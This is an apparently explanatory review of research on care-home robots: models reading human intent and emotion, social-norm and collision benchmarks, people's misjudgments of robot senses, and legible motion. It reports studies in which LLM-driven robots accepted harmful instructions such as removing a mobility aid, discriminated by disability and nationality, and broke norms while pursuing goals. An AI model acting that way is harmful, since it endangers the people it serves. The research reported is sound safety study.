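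Speed may be a bigger problem than accuracy. The models had to predict what would happen in the next two seconds, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took 3.4 seconds to produce its best answers and Qwen3.8-Max took about 16 seconds per video. Both would answer too late for a robot to act on the prediction. ST-GCN is less accurate than the best vision-language model, but it needs only five milliseconds once other software has found the person's joints, so a robot could use its answer in time.

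These are recent models, and the paper dates from September 2026. But the sample included only 25 tray users, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by four percentage points. Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Frowns, and the robot's own mistakes

A resident who frowns at the robot may be annoyed or may be trying to remember whether she ordered soup. Software that classifies faces without using the rest of the scene tends to confuse the two. Telkom University's *visual language models train robots to read human emotions* (2026) describes how Hong and co-authors instead tried a vision-language model built on Gemini 2.5. They gave it videos of robots handing objects to people, sometimes clumsily. Volunteers watched the same videos and described the emotions they saw, taking the whole scene into account.

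The researchers used those descriptions to evaluate the model, so the test measures agreement with onlookers, who can be wrong about what the people in the videos felt. The significance of a pass would therefore depend on the robot's purpose. An onlooker's reading may be enough for a robot that only has to behave as a considerate onlooker would. But a robot that has to know whether a resident is frightened must identify what she actually feels, and a resident who hides her fear well will fool both people and models.

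A robot could also notice its own mistakes by watching people's faces. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) collected 2,452 webcam recordings of people reacting to 46 videos, and a purpose-built model learned to detect reactions to failure. But some people never visibly reacted. A robot that takes a calm face to mean all is well would misread them, along with many people with Parkinson's disease, which can leave a face almost expressionless.

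*Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) describes an error detector that uses a camera hung round a person's neck to film the chin from below. The detector beat standard methods that use ordinary video. It worked especially well on people whose reactions it had already learned, but few care-home visitors would agree to wear the camera.

A robot in conversation can also notice its errors from how people react. If a resident asks for tea and the robot turns on the television, she may pause, frown, or repeat herself more loudly. Researchers run a competition on detecting such moments. One round covered errors in human-robot conversations, and the latest, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026), adds predicting errors before they happen. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) studies a robot that fails several times in a row. Its models could recognise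 further errors from the reactions of a person they had trained on, but the researchers didn't test them on new people. A robot could perhaps learn one resident's reactions over several months, but it wouldn't have that time with an occasional visitor.

### Judging what is appropriate

A robot that reads a situation correctly still has to judge what to do about it. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgment with 2,035 pictures of scenes from a robot's viewpoint, all but 223 of them computer-generated. Each picture comes with actions the robot might take next. At least three annotators labelled each action proper or improper, and the majority label was used.

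The best model, GPT-5.5, had a macro-F1 of 73.9%, while people scored 89.6%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, here "proper" and "improper", so a model can't score well by always giving the more common answer. Since 63% of the actions were proper, a model that labeled every action proper would be right 63% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 39%.

Newer models didn't always score higher than older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.5%, slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored two points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that social judgement doesn't improve automatically as models get better at other things. The differences are too small to show that progress has stopped, and stronger models have come out since.

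GPT-5.5 was sometimes too reluctant to have the robot intervene and sometimes too willing. In one picture, a couple has fallen silent after a quarrel in a counsellor's office, and the model rejected every form of help, including getting ready to pass the tissues. In another, children are reaching for dangerous drugs in a pharmacy, and the model approved of the robot moving in front of the shelf and blocking their hands with its body. The annotators considered this too forceful, though many parents would agree with the model.

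That example raises the question of whose norms the test measures. All the annotators had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked cultural diversity. The annotators also disagreed at times. A person's answer matched a randomly chosen annotator's about 82% of the time, and GPT-5.5's did so about 72% of the time. By that measure the model is 10 points behind people, compared with nearly 16 points when the majority label counts as correct, because some of the answers marked wrong agree with a minority of annotators.

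The pictures also provide little evidence of whether a robot treats different people equally. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) gave language models robot tasks and found answers that discriminated by disability and nationality, among other things. Some models also accepted harmful instructions, such as taking away a person's mobility aid, which would endanger a resident with a walking frame however gently the robot moved. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the findings can't show how often current models would respond this way.

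### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model that correctly labels an action as rude when asked may still plan that action while pursuing another goal. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormAct* with 550 simulated scenes. Each scene gives the model an ordinary goal that it can reach politely or rudely, such as getting across a road by using the crossing or by walking straight through the traffic. The instruction mentions only the goal, but the picture contains everything the model needs to work out the norm. The score depends only on the actions in the model's plan, not on any explanation it gives.

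GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm on the way. Every scene has a checked solution that reaches the goal without breaking the norm.

The researchers then gave the models hints. A broad reminder that didn't state the rule, such as "traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%. Stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. On scenes about staying out of private rooms, compliance rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. The models could evidently follow many of these norms, but they didn't apply them unprompted.

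With Gemini 3 Pro, Zhao and colleagues compared further kinds of help:

| What the model received besides the goal and the picture | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant things in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
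| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

General norms hardly helped. Similarly, in *RobotEQ*, giving GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 documents about social norms changed their scores by less than half a point, although it helped some weaker models a lot. The description of the scene, which contained no norm and recommended no action, helped Gemini 3 Pro almost as much as the rule itself. The main difficulty seems to be noticing that the closed bedroom door, or the line of people by the counter, matters to the task. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of description alone a little, because a person wrote the descriptions and had already decided which details were relevant.

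Even when given the exact rule, the three models reached the goal and followed the norm in only about half of their combined trials. As the hints became more explicit, the models overlooked the norm less often, but failures in which they weighed the goal against the norm and sacrificed one for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9% of trials. For example, a robot might wait politely outside a bedroom and never deliver the lunch. The results suggest that the care home should write its main rules into the robot's instructions, but on these figures the robot would still wrongly enter private rooms in nearly three out of ten scenes.

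Some failures, such as walking into traffic, are more serious than others. None of the models' unprompted plans included washing a dirty dish after use or returning a shared object when the norm called for it. A person who asked a robot only to use the dish might not mind, and might even prefer a robot that does only what it is told. The overall figure of 24.7% combines minor and dangerous failures, so it is a poor estimate of how often such a robot would put someone in danger.

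### Noticing physical danger

Some researchers hope that a vision-language model could monitor a robot's camera feeds and warn of collisions. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested this idea with TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot the size of a large dog shares a home with a person. From three moments in an episode, the model has to decide whether the robot is safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In a second task, it has to predict whether contact will happen within about a second.

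The best macro-F1 on either task was 56%, which GPT-5.5 achieved on the first task with help from two extra cameras that showed the robot and the person from outside. A human expert reached 74%. Macro-F1 here averages the F1 scores of three equally common labels, so blind guessing would get about 33%. The other models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for spatial and physical reasoning. That training reduced false alarms but didn't raise the macro-F1.

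On average, the models recognised 39% of the clips in which the robot was already touching the person, and 21% of those in which it was touching furniture or a wall. False alarms were also common. In near misses, the robot came within 1.5 metres of the person without touching anything. GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 77% of these when it had ordinary colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and at the person's head. Every meeting in the care home's corridor is a near miss by that definition, so a robot that stopped at each warning would stop for about three in four residents.

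With only the views from the arm and the head, the human expert also struggled to tell when the robot was touching its surroundings, because no camera showed its whole body and a light touch leaves nothing to see. A bumper with a switch in it might solve that part of the problem, but a better model wouldn't. The same kinds of failure also appeared in real recordings, so the simulation doesn't fully explain them.

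A model that recognises danger may still move unsafely. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the movements themselves in simulation, using eight vision-language-action models, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.6. The robot arm's tasks include grasping an object by a safe part, working next to a person, and steering round a hand that is holding something. In the harder versions, the hand moves or holds an object that is new to the model. A separate set of tasks tests whether two models built for reasoning about physical scenes refuse unsafe instructions, which range from openly malicious requests to ones whose danger the model has to work out from physics.

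Training on more varied examples made the arm's movements safer, but the arm still often failed to finish the task because it planned poor paths or misinterpreted the instruction. To pass a test, a care robot would have to both move safely and finish the task. For example, it would have to give a resident her cup without touching her hand, and avoiding her hand is the easier part.

### Clips and live encounters

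In most of these tests, the model judges a recording or a simulated scene, whereas a real robot can wait, or move a little closer and see what happens. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied this with a rubbish bin on wheels in a university café. A researcher who looked like a student with a laptop secretly steered it with a joystick. Over five days the bin approached people 106 times. Someone threw something away in 42 of these cases, and the bin left people alone in the other 64.

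Two experts then reviewed the recordings in two-second steps and marked the point at which the robot had seen enough to decide whether to approach or leave. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Before the marked point, the correct action was to keep probing. Someone who glances up from her soup hasn't yet accepted or refused anything, so scores on a test that required a yes or no at that moment would depend partly on luck.

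Bu and colleagues gave their own system the option of waiting. It calls the vision-language model only when someone's gaze shifts or the robot comes within 1.2 metres, which cut the number of calls from 487 to 129. The model then interprets the same clip five times, and if the interpretations conflict too much, the robot keeps probing. This design makes better use of an unreliable model than trusting its first answer. It also eases the problem of speed, but only where a delay does no harm, such as when a robotic bin is collecting litter.

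The researchers evaluated the system on replayed encounters, so the people in them couldn't respond to its choices. A live trial would be harder in ways that are difficult to predict. Wendy Ju, the senior researcher on both the café study and the Cornell study of risky scenes, told reporters that developers who wait until their robot seems to work perfectly are always surprised by how people react to it.

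## What do people get wrong about what a robot sees, knows and intends?

People often assume that an unfamiliar robot's senses work roughly like their own, and that a robot that can chat can do other things too. They correct some of these mistakes fairly quickly by watching the robot, but one-time visitors have little chance to. Most of the evidence comes from small studies with videos or photographs, so it shows which mistakes people make better than how often those mistakes lead to injury.

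### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, explain them with everyday examples. A chemist who predicts how molecules will behave from the laws of physics is taking the physical stance. A driver who expects the car to slow down when she presses the brake is taking the design stance, because she relies on what the pedal is for and doesn't need to know how it works. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it is for, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

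The resident in the corridor could apply any of these to the tray robot. She could estimate from its weight and speed how far it would roll if the motor cut out (physical). She could expect the red button on top to stop it (design). Or she could reason that it will go round her because it wants to get to room 12 and knows she is there (intentional). She will probably do the last, because she knows nothing about its motors or software. Her reasoning resembles the robot's own inverse planning.

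The intentional stance is useful for predicting only some machines. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, contrast a thermostat with a chess computer. Someone could predict that a thermostat will turn the heating on by assuming that it wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has fallen, but knowing how a thermostat works is enough to make the same prediction. Hardly anyone could trace the calculations behind a chess computer's move, but a player who assumes that it wants to win can make a decent guess at the move. Robots could fall anywhere between the two, depending on the robot, the person and the situation. Thellman and Ziemke point out that many studies had shown people taking the intentional stance towards robots, but very few had checked whether it helped them predict what the robots did.

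The intentional stance can mislead when the observer gets the robot's beliefs wrong. The resident works out what the tray robot ought to know by imagining what she would see from where it is standing. But if its only obstacle sensor sweeps a flat plane at ankle height, it may have no information about the arm she is holding out. The stance also fails when the behaviour has no goal behind it. A robot that rocks back and forth in a doorway may look undecided when it has a faulty wheel. The design stance is then more useful, because it leads the observer to treat the robot as a broken machine and keep away.

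People switch between stances. Marchesi and colleagues give the example of a phone owner who hears a beep and simply infers that a message has arrived, but who may ask the voice assistant why it is so stupid when it gets an answer wrong.

### Measuring the stance with photographs

Researchers have struggled to find out which stance a person is taking. Asking directly requires people to know Dennett's terms and to report accurately on their own thinking, which people are bad at. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) describes a less direct attempt, in which children often put rubbish into wheeled bins that moved towards litter and bowed. The experimenters concluded that the children had attributed an intention to the bins. But the children could have worked out what to do without thinking that the bins wanted anything.

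Marchesi and colleagues built a questionnaire instead. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and two sentences that explain what it is doing. In one scenario, iCub receives three coins and looks at them, either because it thinks it deserves more or because it is counting. People move a slider towards the sentence they find more plausible, on a scale where 0 is completely mechanistic and 100 is completely mentalistic.

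The average score among 106 Italian speakers was 40.7, a slight lean towards the mechanistic sentences. Averages for single scenarios ran from 10 to 78, so whether the same robot seemed like a mechanism or a thinker depended on the scene. Of the 89 people who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above. Their individual answers tended to sit near one end of the scale, as if they were choosing one type of explanation each time rather than hedging.

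But the averages depend a good deal on the wording. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences without the pictures, on a scale from 0 (mechanistic) to 10 (mentalistic). The sentences meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3, and the researchers rewrote 15 pairs. Counting coins, for example, still sounds like a mental activity. Marchesi and colleagues also tested whether the average differed from 0, but a few mentalistic answers would be enough to pass that test. The questionnaire supports their modest conclusion that people *sometimes* take the intentional stance towards a robot, but not much more.

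A later version of the questionnaire suggests that people's answers depend partly on whether the robot is shown with a person. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the questionnaire to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 scenarios that worked best together. Those that showed iCub with a person averaged 50.8, compared with 30.6 for those that showed it alone. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so the person's presence may not fully explain the gap.

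*Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a 2022 review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, found that across studies people attributed mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to other people. Socially interactive behaviour seemed to change the size of these gaps, and the robot's appearance and the observer's age and motivation also mattered. The review also found conflicts between people's self-reports and measurements of their behaviour or brain activity, which is a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

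### Can the robot see through the curtain?

Someone who treats a robot as having beliefs can still be wrong about which beliefs it has. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) call this the perceptual belief problem. A perceptual belief is what an agent takes to be true of its surroundings because of what it can sense. Thellman and Ziemke ran four experiments based on the Sally and Anne test, with 155 people in total.

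The participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. An experimenter puts a ball into the basket on the viewer's left, draws a curtain in front of Pepper, and moves the ball to the basket on the viewer's right. Someone then asks Pepper where the ball is, and it points with one arm. People tend to look at an arm that they expect to move, so an eye tracker can pick up their prediction without anyone mentioning the robot's mind. A glance at the arm on the viewer's left means that the viewer thinks Pepper missed the switch. In a practice round, 20 of the 22 people who glanced at either arm looked at the correct one, so the glances did reflect what people expected.

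The first two experiments varied the curtain and the noise:

| What the video showed | People tested | Usable glances | What those people expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout curtain, silent switch | 30 | 13 | 11 expected Pepper to miss the switch |
| Transparent curtain, silent switch | 30 | 10 | 4 expected Pepper to miss it, 6 to notice it |
| Blackout curtain, noisy baskets | 30 | 8 | all 8 expected Pepper to notice it |

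With the blackout curtain, people mostly expected Pepper to see no more than a person would. The noisy baskets are the more striking case. Each basket made its own sound, so a person behind the curtain could have followed the ball by ear. Doing so takes more than a microphone, because the listener has to remember which sound belongs to which basket and realise that it matters. Everyone with a usable glance apparently credited Pepper with all of that. (The paper's results name the arm that would mean the opposite. This looks like a misprint, since Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people assumed Pepper could hear the switch.)

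With the transparent curtain, people should have expected Pepper to see the ball move if they simply assumed it had senses like their own, but they split six to four. They may have been unsure whether a robot can see through plastic, or ten people may be too few to reveal a real tendency. Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge that they could have detected only a large effect with this sample.

Pepper wasn't actually seeing anything in these videos, so the researchers could give it whatever eyesight they liked. In the third experiment, they let the people from the two silent tests go on watching. Pepper now pointed to the correct basket from behind the blackout curtain, as if it could see through it, and to the wrong basket from behind the transparent one. Over five trials, the share of correct predictions went like this:

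| Trial | Usable glances | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

People in the first trial did worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing because they relied on a false assumption. Seeing Pepper's actual behavior just once removed most of the error.

It is less certain what the viewers learned. Behind the blackout curtain, Pepper pointed to the ball every time, so a viewer could have picked up the rule "it points to the ball" without forming any belief about what Pepper could see. That rule is enough to predict the next trial, but a resident couldn't use it to work out whether the tray robot can detect her behind a laundry trolley.

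The fourth experiment tested whether telling people in advance what a robot can sense, which is much quicker than having them watch it, also improves their predictions. Before each video, 32 people read a sentence about what the robot could or couldn't sense, for example that it could see through things opaque to humans. Another 33 read nothing. The informed group made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%) and the other group 16 out of 36 (44%), a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.106). Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may be of limited use, and suggest that people's assumptions were too strong for a sentence to change.

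That reading is possible, but the sample is too small to support it firmly. By a rough calculation, the results fit anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 40 percentage points. With the blackout curtain alone, the informed group did significantly better, by 42 points. A notice saying "this robot cannot hear you" might well help some visitors to a care home, and this experiment gives no good reason not to try one.

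All four experiments have the same weakness. On average, only 38% of participants glanced at either arm in a given trial, and only 27% did in the noisy test. The others may have had no expectation, or may have had one and looked at the baskets. The findings therefore describe a minority of a fairly young group watching videos of one robot, and I treat the percentages as rough.

### From a glance to a footstep

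Thellman and Ziemke mention collisions only briefly, but the link to safety is direct, because someone who believes that a robot knows she is there will expect it to avoid her. The tray robot might have a head with two painted eyes, which might turn towards the resident as she waits at the dining-room door. She concludes that it has seen her and steps out. If the head is decorative and the obstacle sensor is pointing down the corridor, nothing has triggered the robot to stop.

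Overestimating a robot's senses is more dangerous than underestimating them. People who underestimate them, as most did with the blackout curtain, will wait when they could have walked. Those who overestimate them may step into the robot's path, or shout a warning to a machine with no microphone. The hearing experiment is therefore the more worrying one, even though it has the fewest usable glances.

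Some evidence suggests that people track what a robot can see without trying to. In *Can the robot "see" what I see?*, Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023) sat people opposite NAO, a small humanoid, with a screen on either side of it. NAO turned its head to one screen, then a letter appeared on one of the two, and people pressed a key to identify it. The researchers told people that NAO's gaze didn't predict where the letter would appear, but the 46 people in the analysis were still about 18 milliseconds faster when it appeared where NAO was looking. When a barrier blocked NAO's view of the screens, this advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

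The shrinking suggests that people took account of what NAO could see. The remaining effect suggests that a turning head draws attention even when the robot plainly can't see anything in that direction. Both effects are tiny, and reacting to a letter differs from deciding to cross a corridor. But designers who give a robot a moving head should expect people to look where it points, regardless of what its sensors detect.

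Judging what a robot can perceive gets harder when robots differ. In their 2019 paper, Thellman and Ziemke imagine a busy street with three robots, one that can detect people behind walls and vehicles, one that can't see through glass, and one with roughly human senses. A pedestrian who wanted to predict all three would have to remember what each one can sense. Thellman and Ziemke suspect that people start from what they can see themselves and then adjust for the robot. If so, the adjustment would often be too small or in the wrong direction. Practice with one robot might even make people worse at predicting another that looks similar but senses different things.

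One remedy is to make the robot's limits visible. Thellman and Ziemke call aids that do this "white-cane solutions," presumably after the cane that lets other people know its user can't see them. When they wrote in 2020, nobody had tested such aids systematically.

### A robot that talks about basketball

People also misjudge what a robot can do. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa compared a robot's ability with people's impressions of it, and found that people could overestimate or underestimate the robot.

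In the first comparison, Cha and colleagues recruited 20 people online to watch a robot fetch a microwave meal, once in 2.3 minutes and once in half that time. The viewers noticed the difference in speed, but their ratings of what the robot could do around the house barely changed. The researchers call this under-perception, because doubling a robot's speed is a large improvement by an engineer's standards. But one viewer reasonably remarked that speed had no effect on the robot's ability to do other tasks. A robot that carries a meal quickly may be no better at folding laundry. The sample was also too small to reliably detect modest differences.

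The second comparison, with 186 people, is more relevant to safety. In the videos, the robot fetched the meal or dropped it on the floor. It stayed silent, warned the man at the sink about its movements ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), chatted to him about a basketball game, or both warned him and chatted. Viewers then rated how well it could do 14 physical tasks, including taking out the rubbish and looking after a child.

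People rated robots that talked 4.74 out of 7 on these physical tasks and silent ones 4.35, though talking didn't improve the robot's grip. Seeing the robot succeed or fail had a much larger effect, with average ratings of 5.30 after a success and 4.04 after a failure, so people did use the best evidence they had. But a visitor who meets the tray robot between deliveries hasn't seen it succeed or fail, and may have only its conversation to judge by.

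The type of talk mattered too:

| What the robot said | Rating when it fetched the meal | Rating when it dropped the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about its movements | 5.18 | 4.14 |
| Small talk about basketball | 5.59 | 3.93 |

Small talk raised expectations, and the chatty robot fell further in viewers' estimation when it dropped the meal. Viewers found it odd that a robot could discuss sport but not acknowledge the food on the floor. The warnings seemed to keep expectations closer to what the robot could do because, as one viewer put it, they "revealed its limitations". Several people also found them tiresome, which is a problem for a robot that travels the same corridor all day.

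### Abilities that come in bundles

Talk about basketball can suggest a steady hand because abilities tend to come together in people, and observers have a lifetime's practice at inferring one from another. A person who asks "How are you?" can nearly always understand the reply. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, argue that this pattern doesn't hold for robots because engineers can add a social cue without the ability that goes with it in people. A robot can use a simple algorithm to follow someone's gaze without understanding what that person is drawing attention to. It can greet a visitor without having speech recognition. Their most alarming example is a robot that can entertain or even tutor a child but can't recognise that the child is choking on a toy.

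Some of these gaps have narrowed since Malle and colleagues wrote. A robot that runs a current language model can answer "How are you?" and continue the conversation. This makes the remaining gaps harder to spot, since fluent conversation is no evidence that the robot would notice a child choking or an old man sliding off his chair. A parent or carer who leaves the room because the robot converses well is relying on it to notice such emergencies, which nobody built it to do.

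Malle and colleagues doubt that explaining a robot's limits would solve the problem, because people don't read manuals and manufacturers have reasons to make their products sound impressive. Even accurate information may not affect the mental process that makes these inferences. In one experiment they cite, people took the visual perspective of a very human-like robot after being told that it was a wax figure. In another, children who had seen a robot's mechanical side went on treating it as socially as other children did. A robot that explains itself could make the problem worse, because a good explanation might suggest that it is self-aware or cares about the listener.

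Malle and colleagues recommend restrained design, which means giving the robot a narrow role and leaving out signals that suggest abilities it lacks. Their good example is the Roomba, which looks like a vacuum cleaner. An owner who overestimates its cleaning finds out within a day or two. Pepper, by contrast, had arms that gestured, a head that followed people and advertising about an "emotional engine", but they say it had no internal model of emotion.

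They also want manufacturers to add abilities in small steps, so that people can adjust their picture of the robot with each change. That would help care-home staff more than visitors, who never saw the earlier versions.

The cues that raise false expectations of a robot are often the ones that make it easy to deal with, so leaving them out also has a drawback. If the tray robot has no head, the resident can't mistake a turn of the head for a sign that it has seen her, but she also has one less clue about where it is going.

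### Does it help to make the robot look like a machine?

If human looks encourage people to imagine a mind, people might understand a plainer robot more accurately. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots and asked what explanations they would expect it to give for ordinary household actions. The robots were Toyota's HSR, which is essentially a column with a gripper; the toy-like NAO; and Nadine, which could pass for a woman in a photograph.

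Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it referred to something the robot perceived, wanted, thought, felt or chose. By this measure, 64% of explanations were anthropomorphic for HSR, 72% for NAO and 74% for Nadine. The robot's appearance made a small difference (correlation 0.18). Even HSR, a column with a gripper, got mostly mental explanations, such as that it knew what temperature the user liked.

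Part of that 64% comes from how the researchers sorted the answers. They classed "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire, although one could say the same of an automatic sprinkler. Asking "Why did the robot do it?" also prompts people to answer with a purpose. It is more telling that people described HSR as scanning or using a sensor more often than they did the other two. Someone who thinks in terms of sensors may be more likely to ask what the sensors miss, though the study didn't test whether such people predicted the robot's behavior any better.

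Of 1,800 answers, only four referred to a feeling and two to a choice between alternatives. People seem to attribute to household robots only the kinds of mental state that help explain chores.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, found a similar division across a wider range of machines. They had 975 people in the United States rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, such as a rock, an ant and a corporation, on scales from 0 to 100. The AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for agency, meaning the ability to plan and exercise self-control. They scored between 5 and 17 for experience, meaning the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and ChatGPT's experience score was about the same as a rock's.

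A system's scores for experience and agency don't always rise together. Jennie, a robot puppy that responds to touch, scored highest of the AI systems for experience and lowest for agency. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest for agency. So a lifelike body can make people think that a robot feels more without making them think that it plans more. The term "human-like" is too imprecise to describe a designer's choices because it covers both impressions.

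The ranking for responsibility was different again. The measure combined how wrong it would be for the thing to harm someone with how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored 54.6, about the same as a chimpanzee, while a Roomba scored 23.2. Ladak and colleagues worry that people who blame the machine may excuse its makers. A more immediate risk, which the ratings can't confirm, is that a bystander who thinks a car or robot has a duty not to hit her may also assume that it can notice her.

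### Do people mean it?

An obvious objection to much of this evidence is that people may say a robot "knows" or "wants" something without believing it, just as they say a car doesn't like cold mornings. Thellman and Ziemke give the example of cartoon viewers who say Donald Duck chases Chip and Dale because he is angry about his popcorn, but don't think a drawing can be angry. They also cite research in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms but, when asked directly, denied that it had a mind. Malle and colleagues add that someone who returns a robot's greeting may be joining in a pretence or just being polite.

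The objection is probably right about what many people would say on reflection, but the safety problem remains. A visitor can be quite sure that the tray robot is a mindless machine and still step in front of it when its head turns towards her, because she expects it to avoid her. That expectation puts her at risk, and she can form it without any opinion about whether the robot has a mind.

Questionnaires are a poor way to detect this. Someone who chooses the sentence saying that iCub thinks it deserves more coins might believe it, mean it figuratively or just enjoy the joke. False-belief tests are better because they separate the facts from what the robot could have registered. When the ball is where Pepper last saw it, a viewer can predict Pepper's answer from the ball's location alone. Once the ball has moved, she also has to estimate what Pepper noticed, and her glance shows which estimate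 she used.

Even so, the glance can't show that she was taking the intentional stance. She might have taken the design stance, reasoning that the curtain covered the camera and the stored location was out of date, and looked at the same arm. The difference would have mattered little to Dennett, who thought the calculation was the same whether one calls what the computer has "beliefs" or something more technical.

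Experiments of this kind can therefore settle whether people estimate a robot's senses correctly and whether those estimates guide their predictions, but not whether people sincerely think the robot has a mind, let alone whether it has one. For the care home, the most useful test would be simply to record where people step as they walk past a real tray robot with a known blind spot.

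## Can a robot make its intentions readable?

A robot can make its intentions easier to read by moving in ways that show early what it is about to do, or by announcing it with words or lights. In recent experiments, people predicted a robot's next move best from words. Motion alone helped them pass a robot more smoothly, even when they were busy with something else. The same methods can also mislead people, by accident or on purpose.

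### Legible motion and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and correctly. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects once she knows the goal. In symbols:

- The most predictable path maximises P(path | goal), the probability of the path given the goal.
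- The most legible path maximises P(goal | path so far), the probability that an observer would give to the true goal after seeing only part of the path.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference between predictable and readable motion to handwriting. People scrawl in their diaries and write more carefully when someone else has to read the result. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl but might not be able to read it.

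Their method assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. The most predictable path is then the one with the lowest cost, which is often a straight line. To find a legible path, the robot uses inverse planning with the roles reversed and calculates what an observer would conclude about the robot. It scores each path like this:

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(goal | path up to time t) ÷ Σ f(t)

Here f(t) is a weight, such as the time left until the robot arrives, that gives early moments more influence. Early moments matter more because the robot's goal is obvious once it has arrived.

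The two properties conflict when an efficient path would suit more than one goal. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. People expect a straight reach, but for most of the way it could end at either bottle. If the hand swings outwards, away from the wrong bottle, people can tell sooner which one it is going for, although the movement looks a little odd. Animators exaggerate movements for the same reason. Dragan and Srinivasa got the exaggeration by maximising the score, without programming it directly.

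A robot's efficient path also shows people where it is going when the path makes sense for only one goal. For example, a robot that turns left at a junction is moving as people would expect if it were going left, and they can see that it isn't going right.

### A veer to the right

When the tray robot drives down the middle of the care home's corridor, it leaves 45 centimetres on each side. The resident's walking frame is 65 centimetres wide, so the robot has to move over, but it can do so early or late.

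As long as the robot drives straight, its path has the same cost whether it intends to keep right or left, so the resident gives each side a probability of 50%. Suppose it veers right early, so that the cost of its path so far is 1 unit lower for "right" than for "left". The probability she gives to "right" is then 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1/λ)), where the noise parameter λ represents her inattention, as in the model used by Goyal and colleagues. If she is watching the robot (λ = 1), this probability is 73%. If she is distracted (λ = 3), it is only 58%, and the robot would need a cost difference of 3 units to raise it to 73%.

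The legibility score depends on when the robot veers. Suppose the robot scores its path at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The difference in cost at those moments is 1, 2 and 3 units if it veers early, but 0, 0 and 3 if it veers late.

| Observer and robot | Belief in "right" at moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, early veer | 73% | 88% | 95% | 82% |
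| Attentive, late veer | 50% | 50% | 95% | 58% |
| Distracted, early veer | 58% | 66% | 73% | 63% |
| Distracted, late veer | 50% | 50% | 73% | 54% |

Both robots end up in the same place, but the one that moves over late doesn't help the resident while she is deciding where to put her walking frame. Moving over early takes this robot almost no extra effort because it would have to move over anyway. In a wide lobby, the robot would have to take a detour to give the same signal.

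### How much exaggeration is too much?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their definitions with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person going for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and correct answers scored higher the sooner they stopped. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged about 2.5. Other viewers rated how well each path matched what they had expected, and predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher than legible ones on a 7-point scale. The results therefore distinguished legibility from predictability, though both effects were small.

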